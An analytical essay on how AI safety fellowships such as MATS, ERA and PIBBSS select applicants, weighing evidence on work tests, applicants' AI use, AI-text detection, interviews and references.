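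Most fellowship applicants are in a very different position, and many would apply without being paid. But the result is a reason to think that unpaid tasks may put off strong people who have other options or no free weekends, as well as the less committed.

Nanda responds that the task should be worth doing even for those who fail. In Nanda's experience, applicants often learn a lot, and some who were rejected enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research. That is plausible for an open-ended project, which people can keep working on or show to others. I find it less convincing for a standard take-home, since employers often ask candidates to keep those secret so they can reuse them. The favourable ratings of Nanda's programme come from people who got into the paid phase, so they are weak evidence of how everyone else felt about their 12 hours of work.

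### AI assistance

The 24 people marked as cheating on the taste test by misusing AI tools scored as well as those with the top grade, but streams ranked only three of them. A rough calculation from the grades suggests that leaving them out would raise the test's AUC by about 0.03.

MATS is pleased that its grading caught some applicants who used AI, but it can't tell how many it missed. Anyone it missed would probably have received the top grade or one close to it, and streams ranked almost half of the applicants with the top grade.

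Written answers have the same problem on a larger scale. MATS ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37% of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse had at least one answer that Pangram classed as AI-written with high confidence. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their AI safety priorities was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written.

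MATS can't tell whether reviewers were penalising AI use or the answers were just worse. It also warns that the tool makes mistakes, especially with non-native speakers who use AI to polish their English.

The analysis recommended a clearer policy. MATS currently bars applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who do. The MATS Residency, however, allows AI if applicants disclose it. Nanda's 2025 call strongly recommended using AI, because the aim was to see how well people would do research with the tools they would have in practice. Nanda still rejected write-ups that read like careless machine output.

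Allowing applicants to use AI removes the need to enforce a ban, but the task must then leave something for the applicant to do. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with a take-home test for engineers who make code run faster. More than 1,000 people had completed it, with AI allowed. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic was confident in hiring them because of their test results. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns job performance, which the MATS data on work tests do not cover.

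Then Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result. Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Asking candidates to beat Claude seemed no better, since their best strategy might be to watch it work. Hume eventually replaced the task with puzzles in a deliberately strange programming language, but regretted that the test no longer resembled the job.

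Early scores on the new version match the quality of candidates' past work. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the test can still find good candidates with little past work. Models have also improved a great deal since January.

An unsupervised task therefore measures an applicant together with their AI tools. That may be fine for a fellowship, since fellows will use the same tools, as long as some of the differences between write-ups still come from the applicants. Short tasks with one right answer are probably the most affected by AI use. Nanda's task leaves more to the applicant's judgement, though a model can now suggest a problem and draft the write-up too. The sprint at least gives Nanda a second chance to assess applicants.

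Mentors can also ask applicants about their submissions. The autumn 2026 fellow had a 25-minute interview with OpenAI, which began with a presentation on a paper the fellow had received the day before. The interviewer then brought up the fellow's written answer for the stream. The fellow hadn't reviewed it enough and struggled a little, but still got the place.

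## Written answers, interviews and references at ERA and other programmes

ERA chose its 2023 fellows by reading written applications, then interviewing the strongest applicants for about half an hour each. It used no coding test or take-home task. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, published in August 2023, gives figures for each stage. The programme covered several global risks at the time, and fewer than half of the 631 applications were for its two AI areas. The rest were mainly for climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

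Applicants sent a CV, which ERA gave minimal weight, and answered open-ended questions. Some questions tested knowledge of the applicant's chosen area. All applicants also answered the same questions about motivation, reasoning and previous experience. Track record could therefore still count, but mostly through what applicants wrote about it.

ERA invited 80 people to a structured interview with the research manager for their area. The interview tested what they knew and how they reasoned about unfamiliar problems. ERA then ranked people within each area by a rough weighted average of their application and interview scores, in a ratio of five to three. It had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31, partly by letting some take part remotely.

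A strong record could count against an applicant, since ERA considered several people overqualified. ERA also wondered whether to favour people with no other good plans for the summer, who might gain more from a place. It decided not to ask about those plans, because doing so would reward applicants for making their prospects look poor.

### Whether the interviews improved the choice

ERA's interview scores were only somewhat correlated with its application scores, and the interviews changed the ranking considerably. ERA reasoned that it could have skipped the interviews if the two sets of scores had matched closely.

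A commenter objected that range restriction could explain this, since only people with high application scores got an interview. If the two scores correlated at 0.6 in the full pool, for example, they would correlate at only about 0.31 among the top 13% on the application. The commenter suggested that ERA might not have needed interviews.

That doesn't follow, because ERA was choosing among those 80 people, and the form left a lot undecided within that group. The bigger problem with ERA's argument is that a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one, since drawing lots would have changed it even more. To show an improvement, ERA would have to compare the scores with the fellows' later work, and it reported no such comparison. With 31 fellows, a correlation would need to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance. The best reason to think the interviews helped is that structured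 interviews predict performance well on average in ordinary jobs.

The interviews probably also counted for more than the weights suggest. Taking the top 13% narrows the spread of application scores to about 43% of its original size. If interview scores were as spread out as application scores had been in the full pool, the effective weights were 3 for the interview and 5 × 0.43, or about 2.1, for the application. Unless ERA rescaled the scores first, half an hour with one interviewer then did more to separate the finalists than the whole form. ERA had intended the form to count for more because it was far longer.

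### The hours spent on the form

ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form. The 17 fellows who answered a survey reported spending between one and 20 hours, with an average of 6.8. If that average is typical of all 631 applications, applicants spent about 4,300 hours on the form in total, or nearly 140 hours for each place. The total is very uncertain, because sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 6,200 hours, and successful applicants may have spent longer on the form than others did.

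A five-hour take-home test for the 80 people ERA interviewed would have taken them 400 hours in total. So a programme that replaces work tests with a long form that everyone fills in doesn't necessarily save applicants' time.

The requested two-hour limit was also unfair to applicants who kept to it, because they were competing with people who spent several times as long. ERA called the request a mistake and considered moving some questions to a second stage, but it expected to shorten the form only slightly because it thought most of the questions were good.

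### Marking one question at a time

In 2023, ERA's reviewers marked all the answers in one application together. ERA concluded that one reviewer should instead mark every applicant's first answer, another every applicant's second answer, and so on. A harsh reviewer would then lower everyone's score on one question, rather than lowering the overall scores of only a few applicants. Reviewers would also be less likely to let their impression of one answer affect how they marked the next.

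ERA's software didn't allow this, and ERA thought it would have to wait until the deadline to start marking. A commenter who ran a programme with 750 applications said the wait was unnecessary, because they had marked single questions in batches as applications came in.

Markers may still disagree about what they are looking for. In a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), a manager from industry described a failed hiring round in which panel members disagreed about what made a strong candidate, but the final scores hid this. The manager suggested checking how much two people's scores for the same application differ. A fellowship could do this without waiting to see how anyone performs.

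### ERA's current process

ERA now works only on AI. It plans to take 30 to 35 fellows for a ten-week fellowship starting in January 2027. Applicants fill in a form with essay questions, and those who pass have up to two rounds of interviews. ERA contacts referees during the second round. It describes the final decision as holistic and does not say how much weight each part carries.

ERA says it cares most about whether applicants explain their reasoning and admit what they don't know. Research experience helps but isn't required, and ERA has accepted undergraduates who had done strong projects.

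An applicant to ERA's February 2026 cohort reported being rejected after a recorded video interview with no live interviewer. The applicant had heard that more than 3,000 people applied for 30 places. With that many applicants, ERA would have needed about 380 live interviews to interview the same share as in 2023.

Recording makes it easy to ask everyone the same questions and lets several people mark the same answer. But nobody can ask a follow-up question, which is probably the best way to find out whether an applicant understands an answer that they rehearsed or got from an AI model. People who aren't used to the format, including this applicant, may also do worse for reasons unrelated to research.

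### Two student groups that compared scores with outcomes

Student groups at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE) made the comparison that is missing at ERA. Both groups ran introductory courses on effective altruism, which they called fellowships. But the students came to read and discuss, and the groups didn't measure research ability.

| | Yale | LSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | Four in 2019 and 2020, with at most 17 people each | One |
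| Selection scores | Individual interview, scored on several traits | Written answers and CV, plus a group discussion |
| Outcome | Later involvement, from dropping out to becoming the group's president | Quality of discussion, and involvement during the course |
| Result | Correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 | Total score explained about 35% of the variance in overall performance |

The Yale organisers began to doubt their scores when people they had barely accepted became some of the group's most active members. After finding no correlation, they tentatively advised other groups to accept everyone above a basic standard if they had room.

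Commenters raised range restriction here too. The organisers replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the range of scores had not narrowed much.

The small samples are a more serious problem. Combining the four cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.04, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.30. If Yale's interviews were as good as the average structured interview in ordinary jobs, the correlation would be 0.42 among everyone interviewed and about 0.27 among the top half, whom Yale admitted. Because 0.27 is inside that interval, the data can't show that the interviews were useless.

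Yale's decision to stop relying on interviews was still reasonable. The interviews took a lot of time and had shown no benefit across four cohorts, and the group had enough volunteers to teach more people. A research fellowship with 30 places and thousands of applicants can't simply admit more people.

The group interview at LSE was a video call in which four to six applicants discussed an article, an estimation problem and a moral trade-off while a facilitator took notes. Interview scores predicted how well people later contributed to the course, but none of the written criteria did. The organisers suggested giving the interview close to 100% of the weight, whereas ERA gave most of the weight to the written application.

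But the LSE interview was nearly a sample of the course itself, so it is better evidence for work tests than for conversations. Facilitators judged both the interview and the course, so a good first impression may have influenced their later ratings. The total score did not predict involvement alone, which is closer to what Yale measured.

The LSE sample was also tiny, at about ten fellows, judging by the significance level the organisers reported for the main result. When they replaced the total score with its six components, the variance explained rose from 35% to 69%. They took this as a sign that they had weighted the components badly, but with ten people, six columns of random numbers would explain about 67% on average.

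### Interviews and research experience at MATS

Interviews with research mentors can vary much more than ERA's. The applicant who spent 31 hours applying to MATS in 2024 got interview invitations from 12 mentors and offers from five. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors most often asked for ideas on a specific research question and then pressed the applicant to make them more concrete, which is a kind of short oral work test. Some mentors only answered the applicant's questions.

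The applicant seems to have been offered interviews largely because of past research. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors, and only three of them offered an interview. Most of the other invitations apparently came from mentors who had received no written answers. The mentors were most interested in the applicant's benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from language models and tests of how well AI systems act on their own. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception.

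MATS had rejected the same person in earlier rounds. The applicant had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but concluded that having more relevant research experience mattered more. This account suggests that an interview-based process can depend heavily on track record, even when the conversation is mostly about new ideas. But it comes from one unusually successful applicant, so it doesn't show how mentors treated people with good ideas and short CVs.

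Interviews also disadvantage people who think well but not quickly. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that the outcome of an hour's conversation can depend on nerves, the time of day or whether the applicant has recently seen a similar problem. Scott Emmons, who was turned down for an internship at a Berkeley research centre and later became a doctoral student there, said he was weak at solving problems on the spot. Beth Barnes almost had a panic attack during the coding test for a programming bootcamp and probably fell short of its usual standard. On the course, Barnes was not much slower than people with recognised ability, and later led a project testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

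These stories come from people who succeeded in the end, so they show that selectors make mistakes but not how often. The senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people come from the same article. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researcher guessed the early ratings in hindsight.

Barnes has since hired people and found even long work trials hard to judge. Barnes wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but their performance also depended on whether they worked from the office and how much attention they got from Barnes.

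### Research experience at PIBBSS

PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety. Among the 20 fellows in its first summer fellowship in 2022, those with little research experience tended to struggle more. The organisers decided to accept fewer people without graduate-level experience or its equivalent, although they still thought some junior applicants were worth the risk.

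In 2023 the typical fellow was a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc, and the 18 fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than those of 2022. Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 round, were considerably more excited about the research it produced. But they had also added progress reports, a final symposium and six weeks together in Prague, and they gave the reports some of the credit. The better results could have come from this new structure, especially since the organisers had said the less experienced 2022 fellows needed more structure.

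Still, these are judgements of work people did on the programme, and ERA reported none. They also concern experience in general, since most of the fellows came from outside AI safety. A programme that offers little supervision has good reason to give research experience more weight than a programme that meets its fellows every day.

### References from people who have worked with the applicant

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom AI safety organisations hire. It concluded that the strongest evidence was having worked with the candidate directly or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, both more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they couldn't take on someone who needed a lot of help.

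The reasoning is plausible, because someone who has worked with an applicant for three months can in effect report on a long work trial, with no extra work for the applicant. A referee who has supervised many junior researchers can also compare the applicant with them. MATS's interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic letters, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

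However, the interviews recorded what employers believe, and they were about jobs rather than fellowships. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since its mentors write this kind of reference. In MATS's cohort 9, the type of referee didn't clearly predict mentor ratings, though that doesn't test what the referees wrote.

Some of the employers also doubted that three months was long enough to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people.

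The main objection to relying on references is that they favour people who are already in the network. Selectors can also give weight to a referee's fame instead of what the referee knows about the candidate. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* complains that people's attitudes change noticeably when they hear that someone once worked with a high-status person.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) suggests that connections are the most promising way into a first job in operations and other non-research roles, for which there are few fellowships. ERA's 2023 figures show no obvious favouritism in selection towards people with connections. Personal connections and the effective altruism community brought in the most applications, but each source's share of fellows was roughly the same as its share of applications. However, people outside those circles were less likely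 to hear about the fellowship.

Fellowships can also give newcomers the references they lack. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* was written by a fellow who arrived with no doctorate, no formal research experience and no first-author papers at leading conferences. It advises others in that position to spend their time on the project, because a good reference from the mentor would be worth far more than early job applications. Only people who get in can earn such a reference, so a fellowship that requires well-known referees would shut out many of those who would gain most.

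ERA's current process reduces that risk by contacting referees only for applicants who reach the second interview. MATS recommended that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. A fellowship could ask applicants' referees the same questions, as well as how long they worked with the applicant and how many similar people they have supervised. An unknown supervisor who worked closely with the applicant could then give a more useful reference than a famous one who barely knew them.
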